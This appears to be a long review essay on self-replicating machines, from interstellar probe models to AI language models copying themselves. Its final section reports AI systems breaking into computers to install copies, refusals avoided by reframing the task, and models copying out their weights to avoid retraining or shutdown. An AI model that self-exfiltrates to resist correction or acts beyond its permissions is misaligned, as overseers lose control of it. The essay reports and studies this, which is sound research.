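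He also wanted people on Earth to stay in charge. The nearest bases would send Earth a request every 100 years for permission to continue, and would end the mission if they received no positive answer for 1,000 years. The bases would relay the stop order outward by radio or laser, which would travel about 110 times as fast as the probes spread. If the leading probes were 50,000 light years away when the order went out, they would advance only about 460 light years more before it reached them, though any probe with a broken receiver would carry on.

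Barlow conceded that letting the bases accept new software would make them more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses. He also thought it might be wise to limit the probes' intelligence, since their work requires only narrow skills. Wiley, by contrast, relies on highly intelligent probes to recognise dangerous offspring. Limiting intelligence seems to offer better protection against probes rewriting their own descriptions, but it makes the probes less able to notice faults the designers did not foresee.

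### Probes that wear out

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argued that manufacturing errors would stop the probes before they got far. These errors can build up even if a probe copies its description perfectly. Living cells face the same problem, because the ribosomes that make proteins are partly made of protein. If ribosomes are too inaccurate, each generation is worse than the last, until the cell can no longer make working proteins. Biologists call this an error catastrophe. Healthy cells normally stay above a critical accuracy, so their error rate settles at a stable level.

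Kowald illustrated the idea with what he called a toy model:

S(n) = q^n  
T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

S is the share of its original function that a probe retains after n generations, and q is the share that survives each copying. T is the time needed to build the next probe, which grows as S falls, and building stops when S reaches S_d. The constant k sets the overall speed. He assumed that each generation loses 5% of its function (q = 0.95), that building stops at 10%, and that copying takes 500 years at first. If the probes travel at 1% of the speed of light between stars five light years apart, they cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000. They fail after about 45 generations and never get beyond 225 light years.

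In the model, the probes always break down in the end, because any loss of function, however small, eventually brings S down to the limit. The size of the loss determines how far they get. They could cross the Galaxy in steps of five light years if each generation lost no more than about 0.01% of its function. With steps of 100 light years, like Barlow's, each generation could lose up to 0.2%.

Kowald accepted that a probe could be made to avoid the catastrophe but argued that nobody would want to build such a probe. Strict quality control takes time and extra machinery, and builders who live for a few thousand years at most would prefer quick results from nearby stars. This explains the absence of probes here only if every civilisation makes the same choice, or if those that choose differently are all far away. Wiley had already suggested that an advanced civilisation might consist of machines,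 which need not have a fixed lifespan. The copies would also vary in quality, and since better-built probes copy themselves sooner, the luckiest lines would lead the expansion and get further than the model predicts.

Ellery answered in 2025 that precise measurement and calibration would maintain the quality of manufacturing. Instead of relying on its parent's tools, a probe could check its own against a standard that is the same everywhere, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom. This is promising, but no line of machines has yet stayed accurate over many generations of self-replication. Ellery's other safeguards, error correction and limits on the number of generations, do not answer Kowald's objection, because Kowald's probes fail even when their descriptions are unchanged.

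Ellery also cites Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, for the point that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. If each probe builds ten copies and eight fail, the population still grows. This answers the objection that many probes will break down, but it doesn't help if every lineage gets steadily worse.

### Could predators catch the other probes?

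In 2005 the astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some probes might mutate into predators of the others. A finished probe already contains refined metal and working parts, so taking one apart may require less energy than mining an asteroid. If predators limited the probes' spread, that might explain why we have not seen any probes.

Wiley objected that the predators could not catch the leading probes. Those probes move outward at top speed and stop only to copy themselves, which predators also have to do. A predator that appeared east of the home star could not overtake the probes going west before they reached the edge of the Galaxy. It might keep them out of a region behind it, which he called a "predator shadow". Predators that appeared on all sides might confine the probes, but he thought this would take too many mutations. Probes from other civilisations might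 also fill the empty regions.

His objection is strong for slow probes but weaker for fast ones. If eating another probe saves effort, it may also save time. Suppose that ordinary probes take 500 years to copy themselves and predators take 50. At a tenth of the speed of light, with stars six light years apart, ordinary probes spread at about 1% of the speed of light and predators at more than 5%. If a predator appeared at the edge of an expansion 1,000 light years in radius, its descendants could catch the probes on the far side within about 50,000 years. At 30 kilometres a second, however, each flight takes 60,000 years, so copying faster hardly matters. A predator starting 1,000 light years behind would not catch up before the probes had crossed the Galaxy.

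### Predators that depend on their prey

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated the two populations with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. He placed 500 stars in the part of the Galaxy thought most suitable for life and linked them in a network without loops. At each star the numbers of prey, R, and predators, P, change as follows:

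dR/dt = b_R R (1 − R/K) − d_R RP − outflow + inflow  
dP/dt = b_P PR − d_P P − outflow + inflow

The prey multiply at the rate b_R until they approach K, the largest population the star can support. Predators eat them at a rate that depends on how often the two meet, which is represented by the product of their populations, RP. Each meal helps the predators multiply, and without prey they die off at the rate d_P. The flow of probes between linked stars depends on the probes' speed and the distance between the stars.

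In Forgan's main run, each star could support 20,000 prey. He put 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators at one star and left the others empty. The populations spread through the network, rose and fell with a period of about nine million years, and then settled down. Without migration, the model's equations balance at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star. Predators therefore keep the prey about 95% below the number a star could support, which still leaves many to find.

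When Forgan made migration much rarer, the totals took 200 to 400 million years to settle but ended up about the same. When he varied the prey's growth rate or the limit K from star to star, the totals kept fluctuating. Since many prey survived in all these cases, he concluded that predators do not explain the absence of probes.

That conclusion depends on his choice of numbers. In his equations, the number of surviving prey settles at d_P/b_P, however fast the prey reproduce. If predators were ten times as efficient at turning prey into more predators, only about 100 prey would remain per star, though there would still be about 450 predators. Forgan also included the predators from the start, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how likely they are to evolve.

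### Predators that replace the original probes

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, pointed out that a predatory probe, unlike a fox, could also live on raw materials. They therefore gave the predators a supply of their own. With x original probes and y predators, their equations are:

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx  
dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

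Here α is the originals' growth rate, β measures how fast predators eat them, and B is the rate at which originals mutate into predators. The predators gain δxy from eating, die at rate γ, and use raw materials to multiply at rate A. Chen and colleagues assumed that A is greater than γ, so predators can increase even without prey.

The originals then die out. With the values Chen and colleagues chose, the originals decline whenever there are more than about two predators, in the model's arbitrary units. The predators always pass that level because they do not need prey to multiply. Once the originals are gone, the predators keep growing exponentially, at about three-quarters of the rate the originals would have had without mutation. The result is the same even if mutation happens only once. Chen and colleagues expected new predators to evolve later and replace the earlier ones.

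This model has no distances between stars, so it ignores the chase that Wiley described. In such a chase, the original probes could survive for a long time by staying ahead of the predators. But the model shows why predators might not limit the total number of probes, and it describes a clear case of evolutionary escape.

If A is zero, so that predators can eat only original probes, the two populations rise and fall together or settle at steady levels. Ellery likewise expects predators and prey to cycle without dying out, but this applies only to predators that depend on their prey. A newly mutated predator would probably still have its mining equipment and so would not depend on prey. Its descendants might lose that equipment while prey were plentiful, much as Tierra's parasites lost their copying instructions. But when prey became scarce, predators that could still mine would have the advantage.

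Chen and colleagues advised designers against linking a probe's ability to gather material to its ability to recognise other probes as its own kind. A designer might want this link so that a probe stops gathering material once mutation has damaged its recognition. But a mutation might then affect both functions and produce predators that eat only the original probes, which would end exponential growth. The advice is for designers who want the probes to keep spreading. Someone who feared runaway growth might prefer predators that starve without prey, although in Forgan's main run even these would leave about 1,000 of the original probes at every star.

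## How far runaway replicators could spread, and why that would matter (1998–2026)

Kowald and Forgan confined their self-replicating probes to one galaxy. The nearest large galaxy to ours is 2.5 million light years away, but a probe that can lie dormant for tens of thousands of years between stars might manage much longer flights. Armstrong and Sandberg argued in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that any civilisation able to travel between stars could also reach other galaxies, because the main difference is a longer wait.

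In "Eternity in Six Hours" (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described replicators spreading through space as a deliberate project, not an accident, because they wanted to show how puzzling the absence of aliens is. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and to automate any task they can perform.

### Six hours of sunlight

The project starts by turning Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors. Robots build a square kilometre of solar panels on the planet and use a tenth of the power to launch material into space. Other machines turn half of this material into more collectors, which takes five years. The new collectors power further mining, so the swarm grows exponentially. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four. They assumed the finished swarm would turn a third of the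 Sun's output into useful power.

Each probe carries a replicator of 30 grams. They chose this mass by analogy with living things, since an acorn can weigh as little as a gram and still grow into an oak. As an upper limit they took 500 tons, from Freitas's 1980 design. Magnetic guns or lasers would launch the probes, which would need fuel only for stopping. If the replicator has mass m₁, the fuelled probe has mass

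m₀ = m₁ × e^(artanh(v/c) × c/w),

where v is the speed it has to lose, w is the speed of the rocket's exhaust, c is the speed of light and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. The exhaust of a nuclear-fission rocket might reach 4% of the speed of light. Stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light then takes a probe of 31 tonnes, a million times as heavy as its payload.

The table shows their results for three kinds of rocket, with the probe masses rounded up. The last two columns show how long the swarm would need to collect sunlight to launch probes at every reachable galaxy.

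| Rocket | Launch speed | Probe mass | Galaxies within reach | Time, 30-gram replicator | Time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Probes could reach only a finite number of galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries the more distant ones away too fast to catch. For probes travelling at 50% of light speed, the farthest reachable target is now about 4 billion light years away. An essay in Aeon puts the limit at about 16 billion light years for probes travelling near light speed. A disaster spread by probes would therefore have a boundary, though a very distant one.

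Armstrong and Sandberg thought their weakest assumptions were about the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust in the probes' path. Efficiency matters little to a civilisation with this much power. If the fission rocket extracted half as much energy from its fuel, the probe would weigh nearly 10,000 tonnes, but the civilisation could still collect the energy for all the launches in less than a week.

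Dust is a harder problem. They assumed that a probe could fold up in flight to a cross-section of only one square centimetre. A 35-tonne probe with that cross-section would be about 18 kilometres long if it were made mostly of uranium. A shorter, wider one would hit far more dust and need heavy shielding, which they did not include.

The replicator itself is a larger uncertainty. After a flight of up to billions of years, it would have to restart, land on an asteroid and build an industry large enough to take a planet apart. Nobody has built a machine of any size with complete closure, let alone one of 30 grams. Like flights between stars, the project also requires machines that were designed for it or can design the launchers themselves.

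### Probes that feed on interstellar gas

Microscopic probes might not need planets or asteroids. Osmanov (2019), in *On the interstellar Von Neumann micro self-reproducing probes*, considered spherical robots with a radius of 0.1 micrometres that sweep up gas as they fly through an interstellar cloud. A robot of mass M and radius r can make a copy once it has collected its own mass, which takes

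T = M / (πr²vnm),

where v is its speed, n is the number of atoms per unit volume and m is the mass of each atom. At 1% of the speed of light, in a cloud with 10,000 atoms per cubic centimetre, Osmanov gives a copying time of 6.2 years. A hundred robots would then become about 6 × 10³³ within a few centuries.

These numbers are unreliable. His formula gives a copying time of 1.2 days with the mass of a hydrogen atom, but the printed figure fits the mass of an electron. The true time would probably be longer than 1.2 days, because he pictures robots made of graphene, a form of carbon, and carbon makes up only a few parts per thousand of interstellar matter by mass. If the robots caught all the carbon in their path, copying would take one or two years.

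The robots also probably couldn't catch the hydrogen. At that speed, each atom would hit them with about 10,000 times the energy that holds two carbon atoms together. The gas would also slow them down. Osmanov calculates that they could keep their speed by converting about a ten-thousandth of the collected matter into energy, but he doesn't explain how a robot smaller than a bacterium would do this.

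### Waves of takeover between galaxies

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extended Tipler's argument about the Galaxy to the whole universe and asked how rare runaway machines must be if much of space is still untouched. His model has three parameters: the rate λ at which each galaxy starts a wave of takeover, the speed u at which the waves spread, and the earliest date they can begin. In the model, a galaxy that starts a wave, or that a wave reaches, can never again produce observers like us.

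The calculation is simplest in a universe that doesn't expand. If there are n galaxies per unit volume, the expected number of takeovers that could have reached a given galaxy after a time T is

X = λT + (π/3) n λ u³ T⁴.

The first term covers waves that start in the galaxy itself, and the second covers waves from elsewhere. A wave that started a time s ago has filled a sphere of radius u × s, so its volume grows as the cube of s. Adding up these volumes over all possible starting times gives the fourth power of T. The fraction of galaxies still untouched is e^(−X). Kipping's full calculation includes the expansion of the universe, which slows the waves.

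If one galaxy in a million has ever started a wave, waves travelling at a tenth of the speed of light will have taken over half of all galaxies by now, assuming they could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If they could not begin until 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, one galaxy in 240,000 would need to have started one. At almost the speed of light and with the earlier starting date, one in a billion would be enough. Ten times as many waves would leave about a thousandth of all galaxies untouched, because 0.5 to the tenth power is about 0.001.

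The results depend on the waves never stopping or leaving gaps. Kipping left out such complications to provide a simple baseline for later models. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) objected that nobody knows whether a real probe could survive the journey and keep copying itself well enough. If the probes wore out after a few hundred light years, as Kowald expected, hardly any wave would leave its own galaxy.

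Even if the model is right, it limits only how often waves start, which depends on how common technological species are and how likely each is to release a wave. If every galaxy has produced one such species and half of all galaxies are still untouched, no more than about one species in a million can have released a slow wave. If only one galaxy in a million has produced a species, all of those species could have released one. The model sets only an upper limit on the rate, so any lower rate, including zero, would fit the evidence equally well, although Kipping describes the required rarity as a fine-tuning problem.

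Kipping accepts that we can infer little from our existence alone, since observers arise only in untouched regions. He then considers the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle that gives more weight to possible universes with more observers. If waves are more frequent where technological species are more common, the number of observers is proportional to λe^(−kλ), where k is a constant. This number is largest when waves have taken over about 63% of the universe. The result depends on the principle and on the assumption that a fixed share of species releases waves.

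Looking at other galaxies avoids the need for such a principle, but it works best for slow waves that change a galaxy's appearance. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a wave that started a billion light years away and travelled at a tenth of the speed of light would reach us nine billion years after the first light from it. At 99% of the speed of light, the gap would be about ten million years. Machines could also take over a galaxy without changing it much. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that we would probably not notice a single star surrounded by collectors in a distant galaxy.

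### Why distance removes the usual remedies

Nobody can surround a population of probes that is moving outward as fast as it can, so it can't be contained the way health officials stop an epidemic, by isolating carriers. In a March 1998 mailing-list message, the economist Robin Hanson explained that the resources needed to catch colonists who have slipped ahead of the rest grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

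Correcting the machines is hardly easier. Michaud, a former American diplomat, wrote in a 2013 essay that new instructions might take years to reach a probe, and that its makers would wait years more to learn whether it had obeyed. If a faulty probe ten light years away and all its descendants each copied themselves once a year, about a thousand would exist when the makers learned of the fault, and about a million when a correction arrived.

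After most disasters, survivors can rebuild with help from unaffected places. A settlement on Mars could provide that help after a nuclear war or an asteroid impact on Earth. But it would be a poor refuge from machines that can travel wherever settlers can, and its refined metal might even attract them.

Settlers might still survive by defending themselves, since the first machines to arrive would probably be few. They might also escape by leaving first and travelling faster. A commenter on the 2025 essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggested that settlers moving apart at almost the speed of light could put some of humanity permanently out of reach. This would work only if the expansion of the universe separated them from the machines in time. Within our own Galaxy, the machines could still reach them later.

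### Selection at the frontier

Machines might come to spread as fast as possible even if nobody designed them to. Suppose two kinds of probe leave the same star, flying at a tenth of the speed of light in steps of six light years. One spends 500 years copying itself at each stop, and the other spends 400. By the time the slower copier has spread 1,000 light years, the faster one has spread about 1,200. From then on, the faster copier reaches nearly every empty star first, although nothing has harmed the slower one.

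*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models how such competition would affect interstellar colonists, whether people or machines. In the model, each colony grows at an "oasis", such as a star, and then spends its resources on launching "seeds". If it launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey, it founds N/A new colonies. At the leading edge, the winning strategy has the highest average speed that keeps N/A at one or more.

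It follows that N/A is exactly one. If colonies at the edge founded more than one successor each, some could leave earlier or fly faster at greater risk and still have enough survivors to pull ahead. The leaders therefore use all their growth for speed and survival in flight. Tougher seeds help greatly, since halving the risk per light year would raise the share that survive from one in a trillion to one in a million.

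The makers' wishes matter less and less in this process, which is evolutionary escape by a different route from the predators that Chen and colleagues modelled. The process requires colonies that have different goals, or change over time, and are free to act on their goals. Nobody can be able to enforce ownership of empty stars, and there must be enough generations for the fastest colonies to take the lead. Exact copies under central control would not meet these conditions. In another message, in April 1998, Hanson said he had not modelled mutation among self-replicating pioneers and that it was unclear how much would occur.

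Armstrong and Sandberg think there would be too few generations. In their plan, probes fly directly to distant galaxies, so only two or three rounds of copying separate the first machines from the last. This is a good answer if the first builders can launch probes at everything within reach before anyone else does, but a weaker one if rivals are racing. A later paper, *Space races*, notes that Armstrong and Sandberg's plan is not optimised for speed and that internal competition might lead to different strategies.

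Even a fast-spreading wave might not destroy everything. Hanson found an upper limit on the share of oases that colonists would occupy, and thought a wave might leave isolated systems like ours surrounded by large unused resources. If so, Kipping's assumption that every galaxy a wave reaches stops producing observers would be too pessimistic.

Hanson (2008) restated the argument with more emphasis on coordination, writing that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial period. They would probably have to agree before the first fast probes leave, because nobody could catch the probes afterwards.

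### Whether settling other stars raises the risk

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) argues that settlements in space, which many people see as insurance against extinction, make it more likely, because every independent settlement is another place where someone could release self-replicating machines. If 100,000 settlements each have a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so every year, the average wait for the first release is only 10,000 years. The release could be accidental, but JordanStone thinks the most likely motive for causing a galactic catastrophe would be a wish to end great suffering.

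JordanStone's essay gives such machines, once released, a 75% chance of ending a galactic civilisation, which is a personal guess and not the result of a model. To prevent a release, JordanStone proposes a government that spreads with the settlers, can see every dangerous activity and cannot be overthrown. JordanStone concedes that this sounds authoritarian, and suggests a long period of reflection before anyone leaves.

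A release becomes almost certain only if the risk stays above some fixed level. If the total risk starts at one in 10,000 a year, as in the example, but halves every thousand years as settlements improve their safeguards, the chance that a release ever happens is only about 13%. For the total risk to fall like this, the number of settlements would have to grow more slowly than their safeguards improve, which is possible but hard to guarantee.

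The two sides also disagree about whether settlements could defend themselves. JordanStone expects attackers to have the advantage, because machines that can redesign themselves would find a way through any defence. A commenter on the same essay replied that a civilisation with even one swarm of solar collectors would be almost invulnerable unless our understanding of physics is badly wrong. On that view, interstellar travel carries neglected risks but probably would not doom anyone. Nobody has tested either claim, and the answer may depend on who reaches a star first.

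Staying on Earth has dangers too. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* responds to similar warnings by the philosopher Phil Torres and calls his violent picture of the future largely flawed. The author worries that people will take such warnings too seriously and delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

### What would be lost

Armstrong and Sandberg point out that if we are alone, humans and their descendants could fill a vast and otherwise empty universe. They think this may oblige us to protect that future far more carefully than most people realise.

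But if we are alone, a disaster that killed everyone on Earth would already destroy that future, and machines that then spread to other galaxies would add little to the loss. A replicator disaster that spreads beyond Earth is much worse than an ordinary extinction only if people have already settled other stars, or if other life exists or would have evolved later.

The harm to other life could be enormous. If one galaxy in a thousand contains intelligent beings, probes launched at half the speed of light could reach about 116,000 such galaxies. Michaud noted that the inhabitants of a target system might live in pre-industrial societies, which we could not detect before a probe arrived. They could not consent to the risk and would probably have no defence.

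These stakes are so large that the expected loss can be huge however small the probability. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 4.1 billion galaxies equals an expected loss of about 400 million stars. If priorities are set by multiplying probability by value, preventing that loss would matter more than anything that affects only the Earth. Many people see this as a reason to distrust the method. Nobody can tell a chance of one in a trillion from one in a quintillion, and precautions may carry an equally tiny chance of causing harm. Banning replicators, for example, might remove the one technology that would have saved humanity from some other disaster.

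One response is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but the result depends on how one divides the risk. If each of 100 billion copies has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being dangerous, every copy falls below a threshold of one in a billion, yet the whole mission has about a 10% chance of producing a dangerous probe. A designer should therefore judge the mission as a whole. Doing so doesn't help estimate the chance that anyone will ever launch such a mission, for which there is no reliable figure.

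Others doubt that a takeover by machines would be a loss. Farmer and Belin hoped that artificial life might produce a worthy successor to humanity. If the machines had rich experiences and cared about one another, a universe full of them might be better than an empty one. But machines can copy themselves without experience or kindness, and there is no reason to expect either at a frontier where selection favors only speed. Bostrom (2004) warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* that evolution might keep producing complex and intelligent forms while gradually eliminating what makes life worth caring about. Even valuable machines could do wrong by destroying the inhabitants of other worlds.

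### Space law

Michaud ended his essay by warning designers of intelligent probes: "Above all, do not give those machines the ability to reproduce themselves." One reader objected that human colonies also reproduce, and that their descendants could become just as aggressive. No space treaty forbids self-reproducing machines or human colonies.

Several general rules in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than a hundred countries have joined, would apply to self-replicating machines, although the treaty does not mention them. Governments must authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space. They are liable for damage to other countries from objects they launch, and they must avoid "harmful contamination" of the Moon and other celestial bodies. On these grounds, a government could refuse to license a self-replicating lunar factory, or another government could ask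 for consultations about it.

The rules are poorly suited to runaway machines. The treaty doesn't define harmful contamination, and a government cannot usefully supervise a probe if it must wait twenty years for a reply. Lawyers might also disagree about who is liable for a copy that another machine built on an asteroid, since no country launched it, and compensation would be of little use to anyone whose planet the machines had consumed.

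Planetary protection rules are even narrower. The Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, publishes guidelines that space agencies use to avoid carrying microbes and organic material to other worlds or bringing alien organisms back to Earth. A sterile machine could meet the rules on microbes while turning an asteroid into copies of itself. Michaud suggested that similar rules might keep an interstellar probe from landing on any planet that may have life. Such a rule would still allow the probe to make unlimited copies of itself from lifeless rock.

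## AI models that copy themselves (2023–2026)

Nobody has built a machine that can turn an asteroid into copies of itself, but language models have revived the worry about self-copying software. A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training it on text. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it with a single command. Language models can write code and operate a computer through a harness, a program that passes on their commands. A model might therefore work out how to copy itself onto an unfamiliar machine. By contrast, the Morris worm could only follow steps its author had written, and Tierra's programs ran only on the virtual machine Thomas Ray had built for them.

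Autonomous replication means that an AI system obtains computing resources and runs a working copy of itself there without human help. It has four stages:

- obtain a computer powerful enough to run the model, by renting it or breaking in;
- transfer the weights, the harness and the instructions;
- start the copy and keep it running;
- have the copy repeat the process.

If each copy makes k attempts before someone shuts it down, and a fraction s of the attempts succeed, it leaves ks successors on average. The population grows only if

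ks > 1.

The number of copies can grow with a success rate of 6% if each copy makes at least 17 attempts, so a low test score doesn't rule out growth. A model with a high score may still fail to spread if there are few suitable computers to try.

### Testing the stages separately

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a set of tasks called RepliBench in 2025. The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of the computer that holds them, running a copy on new hardware and keeping it running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks.

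That score counts a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model with a 7% chance on each attempt would score about 50%, if the attempts are independent. The institute also scored the tasks separately, so RepliBench did not show whether a model could do them all in a row. In December 2025 the institute reported that success on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. A model with a 60% chance at each of four stages would get through all four about 13% of the time.

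AI companies gave replication less weight in their safety rules over the same period. Anthropic, which makes Claude, at first treated autonomous replication as a threshold for requiring stronger safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, it reduced replication to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

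### Copying to a computer that the model can already use

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process of self-replication, starting with two models in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). The models succeeded in more than half of ten trials. A forum review, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, notes that the models ran locally, were told to replicate themselves and had to copy themselves across a local network.

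In a larger study that followed, Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could replicate themselves (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). The researchers told each system to replicate but not how. Each had permission to use a second computer with only basic software installed, and a harness prompted the model to plan three steps ahead. A trial succeeded if the copy ran separately and answered requests, whether or not it made another copy.

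Pan and colleagues tested only models whose weights anyone can download. A system that uses a company's model over the internet can copy its harness, but both copies stop working if the company switches off the model.

The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. Each system had only ten trials, so 10% means one success, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

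OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models could do only a few of the tasks involved in replication. Pan and colleagues thought the harness might explain the difference, since neither company had described its harness in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Another likely reason is that the Fudan systems already had a computer to move to.

### Breaking in first

In May 2026 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, tested models that had to gain access to the second computer themselves. Air and colleagues told each model to break into a named target, obtain the login details and install a working copy of a model there. They gave the target one easily exploited flaw, no defences and graphics processors powerful enough to run the copy.

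The table shows how often the Claude models and the freely downloadable Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba took full control of the target, and how often they installed a copy that answered requests. It leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Took control of the target | Installed a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
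| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 58% | 33% |

In the best-known result, where the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in under a year, Claude models installed the largest Qwen model rather than copying themselves, because Claude's weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls. Opus 4 already broke into this easy target every time, so the rise came from Opus 4.6 being better at the ordinary technical work of moving a very large program and getting it to run. Among models that copied their own weights, the best rate was 33%.

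The largest Qwen model refused the task in 62% of its runs, and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, refused in 56%. But the Qwen refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task as a competition or a safety test. Anyone who downloads a model can also remove its safety training.

Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could make more copies. They gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model one prompt on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and its successors copied themselves to machines in Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. The researchers had prepared each target and set up each computer so that the same name pointed to the next target. They stopped the chain in India, although the last copy was able to continue.

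This was one demonstration, and such chains may often fail. In separate tests with the largest Qwen model, the researchers restarted successful copies and pointed them at new targets. The model succeeded in 19% of first steps, 9% of second steps and 6% of third steps. If each copy had only one try, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps.

### Size, traffic and suitable targets

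The largest Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes and would take more than two and a half hours to transfer over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought moving that much data through a monitored company network would look suspicious. One of them, Watkins, said the most powerful models currently need too many resources to replicate, and was more worried about human attackers.

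Air and colleagues accept that the transfers and the heavy use of graphics processors could reveal a replicator. But companies that work with AI routinely move large models, and the agents in the tests used several transfer methods, so a defender couldn't look for just one pattern. They also cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If each attempt takes an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in that time. Even at a 6% success rate, it would produce about 14 successors, provided it could find 240 servers as vulnerable and as powerful as those in the tests.

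That proviso is probably the strongest reason to doubt that such a replicator would spread quickly today. Few computers on the internet have suitable graphics processors, and most have defences that the test machines lacked. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable targets would be the main obstacle, but they did not test this.

A replicator could avoid the problem of size by leaving the weights behind. As the forum post *Personality self-replicators* points out, some agents are defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes and can rely on a model that runs elsewhere. These files are more than two million times smaller than the largest Qwen model and would attract no attention in transit. If the agent uses a company's model, however, the company can cut off access once it identifies the agent's account.

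*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm that runs freely available models on the machines it takes over and plans a separate attack on each new target. This flexibility would make it harder to stop than the Morris worm, whose copies all broke in by the same few routes.

### Household devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published experiments on whether small models could spread without powerful servers. The fullest press account is Nolan (2026), *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they could run it slowly.

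In a separate experiment, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put a worm on one of them. Its task was to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. Among the freely available models tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the task, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Small models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence.

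Anthropic did not combine the two experiments, so no model spread from one real television box to another. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that the company acknowledged this, and that its researchers had removed some security barriers from the test network. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs a software company, called the experiment "engineered to succeed", pointing out that Anthropic's own software started the AI programs, the researchers told them to spread, and the target machines required no password.

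Anthropic estimated from past progress that small models could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They could then spread through the simplified network, though not necessarily through real homes. Anthropic expected the number of infected devices to double every few days. At one doubling every three days, one infected device would become about a million in two months. If each copy of the model needed 15 devices, a million devices would run only about 70,000 copies, and slowly. However, the owners might not notice, and many cheap devices rarely receive security updates.

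Security experts disagreed about how seriously to take the warning. In Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the work interesting but saw "vendor exaggeration" in it. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, worried that a worm could improvise on each device and might have no single place where it could be shut down. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought nobody yet knew how likely such spread was. In *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (2026), Bonifacic judged the threat less novel than it seemed.

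### Whether a model would try

In all the main tests, researchers told the model to copy itself. A model that can do this may never try it without being told to, and the UK institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025.

Air and colleagues cite another experiment, in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system working on another task found signs that people meant to shut it down, and then copied itself without being explicitly told to.

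These experiments show that a model can choose to copy itself as a means to some other end, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situations to provoke it. Runaway growth doesn't require a model to make that choice, since a person can instruct it to copy itself, as Morris in effect did. Someone who wanted an unstoppable worm would also first remove the model's tendency to refuse.

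### What could vary from copy to copy

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) says of the Fudan tests that a population of identical models could grow out of control but could not evolve. Copying a file of weights is normally exact, so selection has no inherited differences to act on.

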